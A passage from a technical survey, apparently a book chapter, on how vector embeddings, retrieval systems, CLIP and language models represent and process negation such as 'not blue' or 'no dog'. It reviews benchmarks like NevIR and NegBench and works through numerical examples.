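Two negations bring "bad" back to the negative side but leave it with a quarter of its strength. Each further "not" halves the value, until only the domain remains. The formula is deliberately designed so that two negations don't cancel out, as they do in logic. It suits contraries like "good" and "bad", which have a middle ground between them, better than pairs like "dead" and "alive".

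For "not blue", the formula gives (2, −0.5, 0), which is still clearly a colour. Its cosine is 0.92 with red and yellow and 0.76 with blue, so the alternatives rank above blue. But this vector is also the exact average of red and yellow. Orange, at (2, −1, 0), has a cosine of 0.98 with it and so counts as the best example of "not blue", although a red car is just as much not blue as an orange one. This happens because a single vector can point in only one direction, and "not blue" covers every colour except blue.

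Hermann and colleagues also wanted "not" to affect only the words in its scope, since a car that is not blue is still a car. They examined a type of network that gives each word a vector for its content and a matrix for its effect on other words. A simplified version of the network computes the vector for a two-word phrase by multiplying each word's matrix by the other word's vector and adding the results. The phrase's matrix is the sum of the two words' matrices.

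This leads to a contradiction. "Not" needs a nonzero matrix to reverse the value of "blue". But "not blue" must have the same matrix as "blue" to affect "car" as any other colour would, so the matrix of "not" has to be zero. Hermann and colleagues solve this by giving each word a weight that sets how much of its matrix carries over into the phrase, and giving "not" a weight of zero. "Not" then changes "blue" but has no further effect on "car".

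They did not test the proposal on data. Kruszewski and colleagues see no way to learn separate domain and value entries from text on a large scale. This is a serious obstacle because using the formula requires knowing which entries to reverse.

### Negation as a set of alternatives

A matrix can cover several alternatives without averaging them. Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, represents each word as a matrix built from the vectors of its kinds, so "mammal" combines dogs, cats, whales and so on. The negation is

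not W = I − W

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose blue, red and yellow each have their own axis, so that blue is the matrix with 1, 0, 0 on its diagonal. "Not blue" then has 0, 1, 1. It accepts red and yellow fully and gives no preference to a mixture of them. A second negation restores the original exactly, because I − (I − W) = W.

The formula also gets an important inference right. If all dogs are mammals, then everything that is not a mammal is not a dog, and subtracting both matrices from I reverses their order to match. Lewis tested the formula on pairs of short sentences, asking, for example, whether "some non-mammals run" entails "some non-dogs move". The score is the chance that a valid inference ranks above an invalid one. Without negation, Lewis's best method of combining nouns and verbs scored 0.960. With a negated noun,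 the best combination scored 0.896, below the 0.921 from comparing only the nouns.

Outside logic, the formula again has a problem with "screwdriver". Suppose all vectors have length 1, and "dog" has a cosine of 0.7 with "wolf" and 0 with "screwdriver". If "dog" is a single direction, the degree to which another word fits "not dog" is 1 minus the square of its cosine with "dog", which gives 0.51 for "wolf" and 1 for "screwdriver". The less a word resembles "dog", the better it fits "not dog", which is the reverse of the human ratings.

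Shaikh, Yeh and colleagues (2021) report such a reversal in *Composing Conversational Negation*. In their earlier experiments, the alternatives favoured by logical negation correlated negatively with people's judgements. They got a positive correlation by combining logical negation with "worldly context", a weighted sum of the broader categories a word belongs to, with the closest category weighted most.

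For "hamster", the categories might be rodent, animal and entity, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A guinea pig belongs to all three and scores 1.0, a dog scores 0.4 and a planet scores 0.1. A hamster would also score 1.0, but logical negation gives it 0, and multiplying the two scores rules it out. This addresses the difficulty that Kruszewski and colleagues conceded, because similarity ranks the alternatives and a separate step excludes the word itself.

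In a sentence, the program also has to decide which words the negation applies to. "Bob did not drive to Oxford by car" could mean that Alice did, that he drove to London or that he took a van. Shaikh and colleagues represent the negated sentence as a weighted mixture of every possibility, including those that negate several words. The three words of "Alice loves Bob" give seven possibilities. The follow-up sentence can help set the weights. After "This is not red wine", "This is white wine" shows that the negation applied to "red". Their experiments tested only the negation of single nouns, so the method for sentences remains a proposal.

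### A formula learned from examples

Instead of designing a formula, one can fit it to pairs of sentences. Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites*, did this for a study of Reddit users. A comment such as "Completely valid point" reveals little about its author's opinions unless one knows which post it answers. So they gave each supportive comment the vector of the post's title, and each hostile comment the vector of the title's negation. Since they couldn't write out a negation for every title, they estimated its vector with an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

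h(not S) ≈ A h(S) + b

Here h(S) is the 768-number embedding of sentence S. Using each pair of contradictory sentences in both directions gave 18,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. A and b minimize the squared error on the training examples. On the test examples, the predicted vector had an average cosine of 0.79 with the true one, compared with −0.12 for reversing the sign of the original vector.

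Reversing a vector flips the sign of its cosine with any other vector, so the unchanged vector would have scored 0.12. It was therefore a better estimate of the negation than the opposite vector.

The earlier weather vectors show why. Reversing every sign of "it is raining", (5, 0, 1), gives (−5, 0, −1), which has the right polarity but the opposite topic. Its cosine with the correct answer, (5, 0, −1), is −0.92. A matrix that reverses only the third coordinate, which encodes polarity, gives the correct answer. Only part of the vector has to reverse, as with a change of turn in Othello. An affine map can learn such a partial reversal without anyone labelling which entries encode domain and which encode value.

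The score of 0.79 is less informative about the word "not". The pairs come from a dataset in which people wrote sentences that contradict a given one, so a typical pair might be "a man is playing the guitar" and "a man is asleep". These are contraries, and they differ in much more than polarity. Such sentences also resemble each other, so the constant vector b may account for part of the score. Bayiz and colleagues compared their map only with sign reversal, which is easy to beat.

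A true negation map should be its own inverse, because negating a sentence twice restores it. Bayiz and colleagues trained on both directions but did not force the map to be its own inverse. Minimizing squared error also makes this property harder to learn. When many sentences could contradict the original, the best single guess is close to their average, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. The hue of "not blue" had half the length of red's or yellow's for the same reason. A learned negation can therefore produce shorter vectors because the answer is uncertain, even if "not" doesn't weaken the meaning.

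Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, looked for a consistent rotation instead. They rotated each pair of sentence vectors so that the original always pointed in the same reference direction, averaged the movement from original to negation, and applied that average to new sentences. Across three embedding models and seven languages, the predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.788 with the true negations, ranging from 0.686 to 0.918. Freenor and Alvarez take this as evidence that negation has a consistent geometric form. But if a sentence and its negation already have a cosine of about 0.8, leaving the vector unchanged would score just as well, so the average cosine alone can't establish this.

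*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured this more directly by subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" in a model that matches texts with images. The difference was 31% as long as the embedding, and the differences for separate concepts had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other. In this model, "not" therefore acts somewhat like the simplest formula, adding a fixed vector. If "X" and "not X" have the same length, a shift of 31% leaves a cosine of about 0.95 between them, whereas turning a vector into its opposite would take a shift of 200%.

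## Search by similarity: text and images described with "not" or "no"

In most of the embedding models discussed so far, a phrase and its negation have similar vectors. A search engine that ranks results by similarity may therefore return nearly the same list for "hotels that allow dogs" and "hotels that don't allow dogs".

### How similarity search works

An embedding model turns each document into one vector ahead of time, and the search system stores these vectors. When someone enters a query, the model embeds it, and the system ranks the documents by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's. If every vector has length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, so a search runs the network once and computes one dot product per document. Systems that find images from a description work the same way, but they use one network for text and another for images, both producing vectors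 in the same space.

Developers train these models on matching pairs, such as questions with their answers or photographs with their captions. For each query q in a batch of pairs, the loss is

−ln( exp(k·cos(q, d⁺)) / Σ exp(k·cos(q, d)) )

where d⁺ is the matching document, the sum covers every document d in the batch, and k is a scale factor. This is the loss for next-token prediction with documents in place of tokens. It moves each query towards its match and away from the rest of the batch.

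How much a model learns about "no" depends on the other photographs in the batch. Suppose k is 10 and the caption "a beach with no people" has a cosine of 0.90 with its own photograph, an empty beach, and 0.10 with photographs of a kitchen and a bus. The correct photograph gets a probability of 0.999 and the loss is 0.0007, so training changes almost nothing, even if the words "no people" had no effect on the caption's vector. If a crowded beach with a cosine of 0.88 replaces the bus, the probability drops to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60. Using the word "no" to distinguish the two beaches would now reduce the loss substantially. Researchers call such a close but wrong match a hard negative, and random batches seldom contain one.

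Opposite words get similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. A sentence and its negation get similar vectors for the same reason, and also because the topic alone is usually enough to pick out the matching text or image.

### Sentences and their negations

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested general-purpose embedding models that did well on standard benchmarks. One example compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its negation. Eight of nine models gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. The table shows five of the models.

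| Model | Cosine with the paraphrase | Cosine with the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For a larger test, Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. For pairs rated below 0.2, the models put the first sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence 99.3% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so 51.6% of the time. Above 0.8, where the other sentence was a paraphrase of the first, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77.3% of cases.

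The models therefore score a sentence and its negation about as similar as pairs that people would rate between 0.6 and 0.8. People gave similar ratings to the contradictory pairs in SICK, with an estimated mean of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao calls the models' result a lack of negation awareness. It may be fairer to say that the models measure relatedness, which mostly depends on subject matter, and that this is the wrong measure for someone who needs to know which sentence is true.

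Cao's remedy changes the weight of each entry in the vector without changing the model. A cosine is a sum with one term for each entry. For every entry, Cao computed how much more it adds to a sentence's cosine with a paraphrase than to the sentence's cosine with a negation. Cao averaged this difference over training examples and gave larger weights to the entries with larger averages. In the earlier weather example, "it is raining", (5, 0, 1), and "it is not raining", (5, 0, −1), have a cosine of 0.92. Multiplying the third entry by five gives (5, 0, 5) and (5, 0, −5), which have a cosine of 0.

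In real models the gain was smaller. The eight main models picked the paraphrase over the negation 81.9% of the time with the new weights, up from 77.3%, while their correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one percentage point. In a harder test, models had to pick the correct paraphrase among three sentences that combine negations with antonyms. Weights from the simple test raised the average on this test from 58.6% to 61.0%, while weights fitted to 200 of its examples raised it from 59.2% to 73.7%. So the vectors contain more information about negation than an ordinary cosine uses, but the entries that help with a plain "not" differ somewhat from those that help when an antonym is also involved.

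### NevIR

*NevIR* (2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests how search systems handle negation. Each item has two nearly identical documents that differ by a negation, such as one describing a locked box and one describing an unlocked box, and two queries that each fit only one of the documents. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing scores 25%.

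A system that ignores negation will usually rank the same document higher for both queries, perhaps because that document is slightly shorter. It then gets one query right and the other wrong, which scores zero. This is why many systems score well below 25%, and such a low score doesn't mean that they reverse negations.

The condition for success is easy to write down. Let the two query vectors be q + n and q − n, so that q is what they share and n is half the difference between them. Let δ be the vector of the first document minus that of the second. The system ranks both queries correctly only if

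n·δ > |q·δ|

The difference between the queries has to outweigh any preference for one document over another that both queries share. The size of n alone doesn't determine whether it does.

In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the original tests and added newer systems. People score 100%.

| What the system compares | Range of scores | Best system |
|---|---|---|
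| Word counts | 2.0% | TF-IDF |
| Learned weights for words | 7.9–9.9% | SPLADE-v3 |
| One vector per token | 12.8–19.8% | ColBERTv1 |
| One vector per text | 6.5–39.0% | GritLM-7B |
| Query and one document, read together | 24.9–65.2% | jina-reranker-v2 |
| Query and both documents, read together by a language model | 11.4–77.3% | o3-mini |

Every model that uses one vector per text, except GritLM, scored below chance, including OpenAI's larger embedding model at 22.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored highest overall, and newer language models may well do better. Van den Elsen and colleagues looked at mistakes by o3-mini and GPT-4o, and many seemed to involve hard cases, such as whether an invitation to an "informal exhibition" meant that an event was officially organized.

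### Reading the query and the document together

A cross-encoder takes the query and a document as one input and scores the pair. Attention can then connect a "not" in the query with an "unlocked" in the document before the model compresses anything into a single vector. An embedding model encodes each document before the query is available, so the information it keeps can't depend on the query.

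The ranges in the table cover models of different sizes and training data, but two of the models are fairly comparable. RepLlama and RankLlama both start from Llama 2 with 7 billion adjustable numbers and were trained on the same collection of search queries. RepLlama embeds queries and documents separately and scores 13.0%, while RankLlama processes them together and scores 31.6%. Processing them together clearly helps, but it doesn't guarantee a high score, since a small language model given the query and both documents scored only 11.4%.

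A cross-encoder takes a lot of computation because it has to run once for every pair of query and document, and it can't start before the query arrives. Search systems therefore use an embedding model or word counts to find a few dozen or a few hundred candidates, then have a cross-encoder or language model reorder them. If the first step fills the list with documents about what the searcher wanted to exclude, the second step can move them down but can't add better ones.

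### Training on negations

All the systems that van den Elsen and colleagues trained on NevIR's own examples improved. The embedding model reached about 50% and the cross-encoder about 71%. But the embedding model became much worse at ordinary search. In one example it stopped matching the name in the query and preferred documents about other famous people. The researchers scored each ordinary search as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if none was in the top ten, and averaged the scores. The version of the model that did best on NevIR averaged only 0.06. A version from a different point in training averaged 0.20 and scored just over one percentage point lower on NevIR, so some of the damage was avoidable.

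Training on NevIR also didn't help most systems with ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Only the cross-encoder improved on each benchmark after training on the other. The other systems may have learned patterns in NevIR's examples rather than how negation changes meaning.

More varied training data could help with this. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences with four kinds of negation:

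- negating the verb ("is not flying")
- using a word like "no" or "never"
- adding a prefix or suffix ("non-flying")
- replacing the main verb with an opposite ("is grounded")

GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, with words such as "reportedly". After filtering, 31,000 sentences remained, each with four negated versions and two hedged versions, which gives 248,000 combinations of a sentence, a hedged version and a negated version. Truong and colleagues then trained MPNet, an embedding model, to put each sentence close to its hedged versions and far from its negated ones.

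The original model gave "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, the two values were 0.39 and 0.85. The cosine rose for the sentence with "no doubt", so the model evidently didn't just learn to lower the similarity of every sentence that contains "no". MPNet's NevIR score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, slightly above that of GritLM, a far larger model.

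Its average score on ordinary retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Truong and colleagues attribute such losses to forgetting, which is common when a model trains on a new task, but their own comparison suggests a more specific cause, the generated negations. On a smaller set of retrieval tests, training on the hedges without the generated negations left the score about the same (48.5 before, 48.8 after), while training on the negations without the hedges cut it to 30.9. Moving a sentence far from its negation makes it harder to find both sides of a question, such as whether coffee causes heart disease. Other searches need the two sides kept apart, but the same cosine is used for both kinds of search.

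Language models that read both documents have less of this problem. Llama 3 with 8 billion adjustable numbers scored 74.0% on NevIR without special training, and 78.1% after training on the same generated sentences. (Its score on grade-school arithmetic fell from 75.4% to 67.1%, so this wasn't free either.)

### Changing the score instead of the model

Other methods leave the vectors as they are and change the arithmetic. *NSFL* (2026) scores a document for a negated query by doubling its similarity to the negated query and subtracting its similarity to the affirmative one. In the notation above, this replaces q − n with

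2(q − n) − (q + n) = q − 3n

which triples the part that carries the negation. It raised NevIR's pairwise accuracy by 19% to 25%. The method needs the affirmative query as well, so something else has to recognize the negation and remove it first.

Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, subtract from a document's score a multiple of its similarity to whatever the searcher wants to exclude, such as "tulips" in the flower query. With dot products, this is the same as subtracting a multiple of the vector for "tulips" from the query vector, much like Widdows's formula for "rock" without "music". Subtracting too much would therefore also lower the ranking of documents about daffodils. Kim and colleagues do report a clear trade-off on ExcluIR between keeping relevant documents and keeping out excluded ones.

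*CoDeR* (2026) trains a separate score for whether a document is compatible with the query's conditions. On NevIR and ExcluIR, methods that penalize incompatible documents moved the first incompatible document further down the list, but rewriting the query still left such documents near the top.

### Photographs without a dog

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, embeds images and text in a shared space. *Similarity Is Not Logic* found that "not" shifts a text's CLIP vector by 31% of the vector's length. The study also measured how this shift affects searches of COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

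CLIP handles queries like "a dog" well. Across object types, it scores a photograph that contains the object above one that doesn't 88% of the time. Changing the query to "no dog" should reverse the ranking, but the rankings for "a X" and "no X" had an average correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The average was 0.95 for a query and a trivial rewording of it, and 0.27 for two unrelated queries. Adding "no" therefore changed the order of the photographs about as much as a trivial rewording did.

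This seems inconsistent with a shift of 31%, especially as the shifts for different objects point in similar directions (their average cosine is 0.62). Part of the explanation is that the 31% and the 0.62 are for "not X", while the 0.94 is for "no X", which carried a weaker signal. The rest depends on how the photographs are arranged.

#### The concept and the remainder

The researchers split the vector of a negated query into two parts. The concept part is the projection of the vector onto the one for "a dog". The remainder is whatever is left over, and it is perpendicular to "a dog". Since the score is a dot product, it splits in the same way:

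score = image · concept part + image · remainder

Suppose "a dog" is (1, 0) and the negated query is (0.96, 0.28), so the concept part is (0.96, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.28). The shift between the queries is 28% of their length, close to the measured figure. Three photographs have these values in the two coordinates:

- Rex, a photograph of a dog: (0.30, 0.02)
- Street, with no dog: (0.20, 0.06)
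- Lake, with no dog: (0.20, 0.01)

The photographs' other coordinates don't affect the scores, because both queries have zeros there. For the negated query, Rex scores 0.96 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.02 = 0.294 and Street scores 0.209, so the dog still comes first. The remainder alone would put Street above Rex, 0.017 to 0.006, but that difference is much smaller than Rex's lead on the concept part.

One can test this by multiplying the remainder by a number before adding it back.

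| Remainder multiplied by | Rex | Street | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.316 | 0.276 | 0.206 |
| 10 | 0.344 | 0.360 | 0.220 |

With a multiplier of 10, Street overtakes Rex. Lake cannot overtake Rex however large the multiplier is, because Lake's second coordinate is lower than Rex's, so adding more of the remainder favors Rex.

CLIP behaved similarly. With ordinary scores, a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 12% of the time for a negated query. The photograph with the object therefore scored higher about as often as it did for "a X" (88%). Amplifying the remainder raised the 12% to about 66%. The limit is 68%, the remainder's accuracy when it ranks the photographs alone.

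So CLIP's text vectors contain a usable trace of negation that ordinary scoring obscures. The trace is weak, though, since guessing would get 50%. In a separate comparison of phrasings, the remainder alone got 65% for "not a X", 59% for "without a X" and 53% for "no X". "No X" is the most natural phrasing for describing a photograph, and it has almost no signal to amplify.

### Applying "not" outside the score

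If CLIP can recognize a dog, a program can handle the "no" itself. The researchers converted the similarity s between a photograph and "dog" into a probability,

p = σ(30(s − 0.22))

where σ is the sigmoid function and the two constants come from a small set of labelled images. The score for "no dog" is then 1 − p. With a similarity of 0.30, Rex has p = 0.92 and scores 0.08. Street and Lake, at 0.20, have p = 0.35 and score 0.65.

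The table gives the chance that a photograph without the object scores higher than one with it. The five models in the middle were all trained further to handle negation or sentence structure.

| Method, for the query "no X" | Correct order |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.2% |
| NegCLIP | 9.3% |
| NegCLIP-NegFull | 10.9% |
| CLIP-NegFull | 12.7% |
| CoN-CLIP | 17.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 19.0% |
| CLIP with 1 − p | 88.7% |

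Since 1 − p falls whenever the similarity rises, this method exactly reverses the ranking for "X". Its 88.7% accuracy is therefore just CLIP's accuracy at recognizing objects.

The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is the use of one similarity score, and that training the encoder can't reliably fix this. For a single "no", this seems too strong. Cosine similarity allows a text encoder to give "no dog" the vector opposite to "dog". Every dot product would then change sign, which would give exactly the same ranking as 1 − p. The results show that five attempts at training didn't produce such a vector, but they don't show that training can't produce one.

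The argument is stronger for queries that combine conditions, such as "umbrella and no person". Suppose one photograph scores 0.95 for having an umbrella and 0.3 for having no person, and another scores 0.6 for both. A dot product can only add up the evidence, and a plain average ranks the first photograph higher, 0.625 to 0.6, although it probably has a person in it. The full method combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. The photographs then score 0.46 and 0.6, so the second ranks higher.

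In this method, a language model first lists the objects in the query and marks the ones that should be absent. It must treat "no smoking sign" as the name of a sign. The program scores each object separately, combines the scores, and uses the result to correct CLIP's original score, which preserves information about the scene and style. On a test of choosing the correct one of two captions for a photograph, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for the best model with further training. Performance on ordinary search barely changed. The method depends on how well CLIP recognizes each object. Accuracy was 90.4% for objects that CLIP detects well and 76.0% for those it detects poorly.

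### The case for better training data

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, blame the training data. Captions usually describe what a photograph shows and seldom mention what is missing. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions in such data contain a negation. With so few examples, and even fewer hard negatives, a model could hardly learn what "no" means, and its failure would be weak evidence about what similarity scores can do.

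Alhamoud and colleagues built a benchmark, NegBench, with about 79,000 examples. In one task, the system searches for a photograph using its caption plus a statement such as "There is no x in the image". In the other, it chooses the correct one of four descriptions of a photograph, some of which deny things that are there or mention things that aren't. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

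They then made training data from about 10 million photographs with captions. A language model listed the objects in each caption and suggested related objects that might be absent, a detector checked the photograph for them, and the language model wrote new captions that mentioned what was absent. One set, NegCap, has three such captions per photograph. A larger set, NegFull, adds multiple-choice examples, each with three wrong captions designed to be hard negatives. The table shows results on COCO. The search figures are the percentage of queries that returned the right photograph among the first five results.

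| Model and extra training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP, original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CLIP, NegCap | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP, NegFull | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP, none | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP, original captions | 70.2 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
| NegCLIP, NegCap | 68.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |
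| NegCLIP, NegFull | 69.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

The large gains in multiple choice must come from the negations, because more training on the original captions didn't produce them. In search, only about a third of the gain needed the negations. NegCap improved CLIP's results on queries with negation by 9.8 points, but the original captions alone improved them by 6.5. These queries also include a full description of the right photograph, which a system can match without using the "no".

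Even after this training, the two NegFull models put photographs in the correct order for "no X" only about one time in nine. A model can get much better at choosing captions and no better at ranking photographs, because choosing a caption compares two texts for one photograph, while ranking compares two photographs for one text. Suppose training changes the score for "no dog" to half the score for "a dog" plus 0.125. Rex then scores 0.30 for "a dog" and 0.275 for "no dog", so the model correctly chooses "a dog". Street scores 0.20 and 0.225, so the model correctly chooses "no dog". But a search for "no dog" ranks Rex above Street, 0.275 to 0.225, because the vector still points towards dogs, though less strongly.

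In the two-caption test, the NegFull models chose correctly in 74% and 77% of the single-negation cases, against 58% for CLIP, so the training evidently improved their handling of negation. To reverse a ranking, however, it would have to move the vector for "no dog" far enough to favour photographs without dogs. Training that compares photographs with and without the object for the same negated caption might do this, but NegFull uses only captions as hard negatives.

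Retraining on better data still beats the external method on search with negation, which raised CLIP's score there only from 48.0 to 50.8. The external method is ahead on multiple choice, with a score of 60.3. *Not Just What's There* also objects that retraining overwrites what CLIP has already learned and may not carry over to other kinds of image, so it adds modules for negation to an unchanged CLIP.

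### Encoding a negation and acting on it

The consistent shift for "not" shows that CLIP distinguishes "X" from "not X" to some extent. Alhamoud and colleagues plotted CLIP's text vectors for the two in two dimensions and found that they overlapped, which suggested to them that CLIP doesn't distinguish them. But a plot of the two directions with the most variation can easily leave out a direction with less. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, also traced the processing of negation to particular parts of the text encoder, so the word has an identifiable effect inside the network.

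But a probe can read information that doesn't affect the output, as with the coordinate for French or English in the two-output network. In a search, a direction along which the photographs' vectors hardly differ has almost no influence on the results.

The remedy depends on whether the encoding or the scoring has failed. For "not X", the encoding is weak but points the right way, so amplifying it helps. For "neither X nor Y", the remainder alone picks out the right photographs only 17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It seems to record that both objects were mentioned, which raises the scores of photographs that contain them, so amplifying it can't help. "Not X and not Y" does equally badly, so the grammar of "neither" isn't the cause. Splitting the query into separate objects avoids the problem because CLIP no longer has to encode the negation. Accuracy on choosing captions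 for these queries then rises from 54.4% to 82.4%.

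## Language models completing phrases such as "an animal that is not an amphibian"

Unlike a search system, which only has to rank existing documents or photographs against a negated query, a language model has to produce the answer itself. To complete "an animal that is not an amphibian is a", the model has to generate a word that doesn't appear in the phrase.

### "A robin is not a ..."

The best-known early tests used BERT, which reads a sentence with one word hidden and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, combined 18 nouns such as "robin" with a category that fits and one that doesn't, in affirmative and negated sentences, 72 in all. "Bird" should be more probable than "tree" after "A robin is a", and less probable after "A robin is not a". BERT was very good at finding the right category in the affirmative sentences,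 but the "not" made little difference to its predictions. (The sentences come from a 1983 experiment in which readers' early brain responses didn't adjust to the "not" either.)

Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze came to the same conclusion in 2020 with a larger set of factual sentences. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, rebuilt that set and tested the larger version of BERT on it. After "A beagle is not a type of", BERT gave "dog" a probability of 0.83, and after "Birds cannot" it gave "fly" 0.76. Across the set's four collections of facts, BERT's top word was the same with and without the negation in 32% to 90% of pairs. The top word for the negated sentence was the known answer to the affirmative one, and therefore false, in 3% to 58% of cases. This range is lower because BERT often didn't give the known answer even to the affirmative sentence.

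These sentences are a harsh test because almost any noun makes "A robin is not a ..." true, so a model has very little information for predicting the next word. Later studies by Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) and by Kletz and others (2023) used tests that didn't rely on factual knowledge. They used pairs of sentences in which the first made a certain word either very likely or impossible in the second, depending on a negation. The larger models adjusted their predictions, so the claim that such models can't distinguish affirmative from negated sentences was too strong.

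*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study that tested GPT-3 and related models on six negation tests. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, and only further training to follow instructions helped.

### Commercial models in 2026

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked current models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" Some questions were about facts, some required reasoning over supplied documents, and some were about images. When a model answered the original question correctly, the researchers checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated version and, if so, whether that answer was the right kind of thing, such as another city.

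| Model | Original question correct | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 repeated "Madrid", or its equivalent, about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 52% of the time. Within the Gemma family, larger models did better. Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, although knowing the answer ought to make it easier to avoid.

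People seldom ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so some of these repeats may occur because a model treats the question as a mistaken version of the usual one. GPT-5.6 Luna also did the marking, although it agreed with the majority of three human markers on 98% of repeats.

Results on logic puzzles are very different. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated sets of rules such as "e is true if f is not true" and "f is true if e is not true". These two rules allow e to be true and f false, or the reverse, so whether e counts as true depends on how "not" is read. The answer is yes if e has to be true in only one consistent arrangement, no if it has to be true in all of them, and "undefined" under a reading with three truth values. When the prompt specified the reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly on the main 120 rule sets.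 Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

Claude Sonnet 5 therefore applied several technical definitions of "not" without error, yet it often gave the same answer to a simple question with "not" as without it. The tasks are too different to compare directly, and the models wrote out their reasoning in the puzzles. But the contrast suggests that a wrong completion is poor evidence that a model can't process negation.

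### Suppression and construction

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for the cause of wrong completions inside six open models with around 7 billion adjustable numbers each. They wrote 81 questions themselves and had GPT-4 add another 81. Each of the 162 questions went into four templates, which gave 648 prompts:

- "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:"
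- "An animal that is not an amphibian is"
- "Something that is an animal and not an amphibian is"
- "What is an animal that is not an amphibian? It is"

Every negated prompt has an affirmative counterpart, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is", and every pair has two candidate answers, here "frog" and "dog".

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could complete "an animal that is not an amphibian" with "dog". With suppression, it raises the logits of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. With construction, it builds a vector for "not an amphibian", which raises the logits of other animals, such as mammals.

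One can't tell which of these happened from the output for two candidate answers. Suppose "animal" gives "frog" and "dog" a logit of 3 each. Suppression might lower "frog" to 1, or construction might raise "dog" to 5. Either way, the logit for "dog" is 2 higher, which makes it 7.4 times as probable as "frog". Telling the two apart requires looking at the layers before the readout.

### Why a vector for "not" can't name the answer

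For many factual prompts, a model can add up separate pieces of evidence. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" a more likely answer. "Not" can't contribute this way, because it doesn't favour any answer on its own.

Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 2 when the prompt asks for an amphibian, and trails it by 2 when the prompt asks for a mammal. If "not" only added a fixed vector n to the last hidden state, it would change frog's lead by

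n·(u_frog − u_dog)

which is the same number in both prompts. For "dog" to win after "not an amphibian", this number has to be below −2. For "frog" to win after "not a mammal", it has to be above 2. No vector can do both.

The linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT also failed because a weighted sum can't compute a product. A model therefore has to combine "not" with the word it negates in nonlinear layers before the readout.

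### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues measured the models' accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of prompts in which the right answer has a higher logit than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which replacing the affirmative prompt with the negated one moves the difference between the two logits in the right direction.

A model can be sensitive to negation and still give the wrong answer. If the logit for "frog" is 5 higher than the logit for "dog" in the affirmative prompt and 1 higher in the negated one, "frog" goes from 148 times as probable as "dog" to 2.7 times. That is a large change in the right direction, but "frog" is still the more probable answer.

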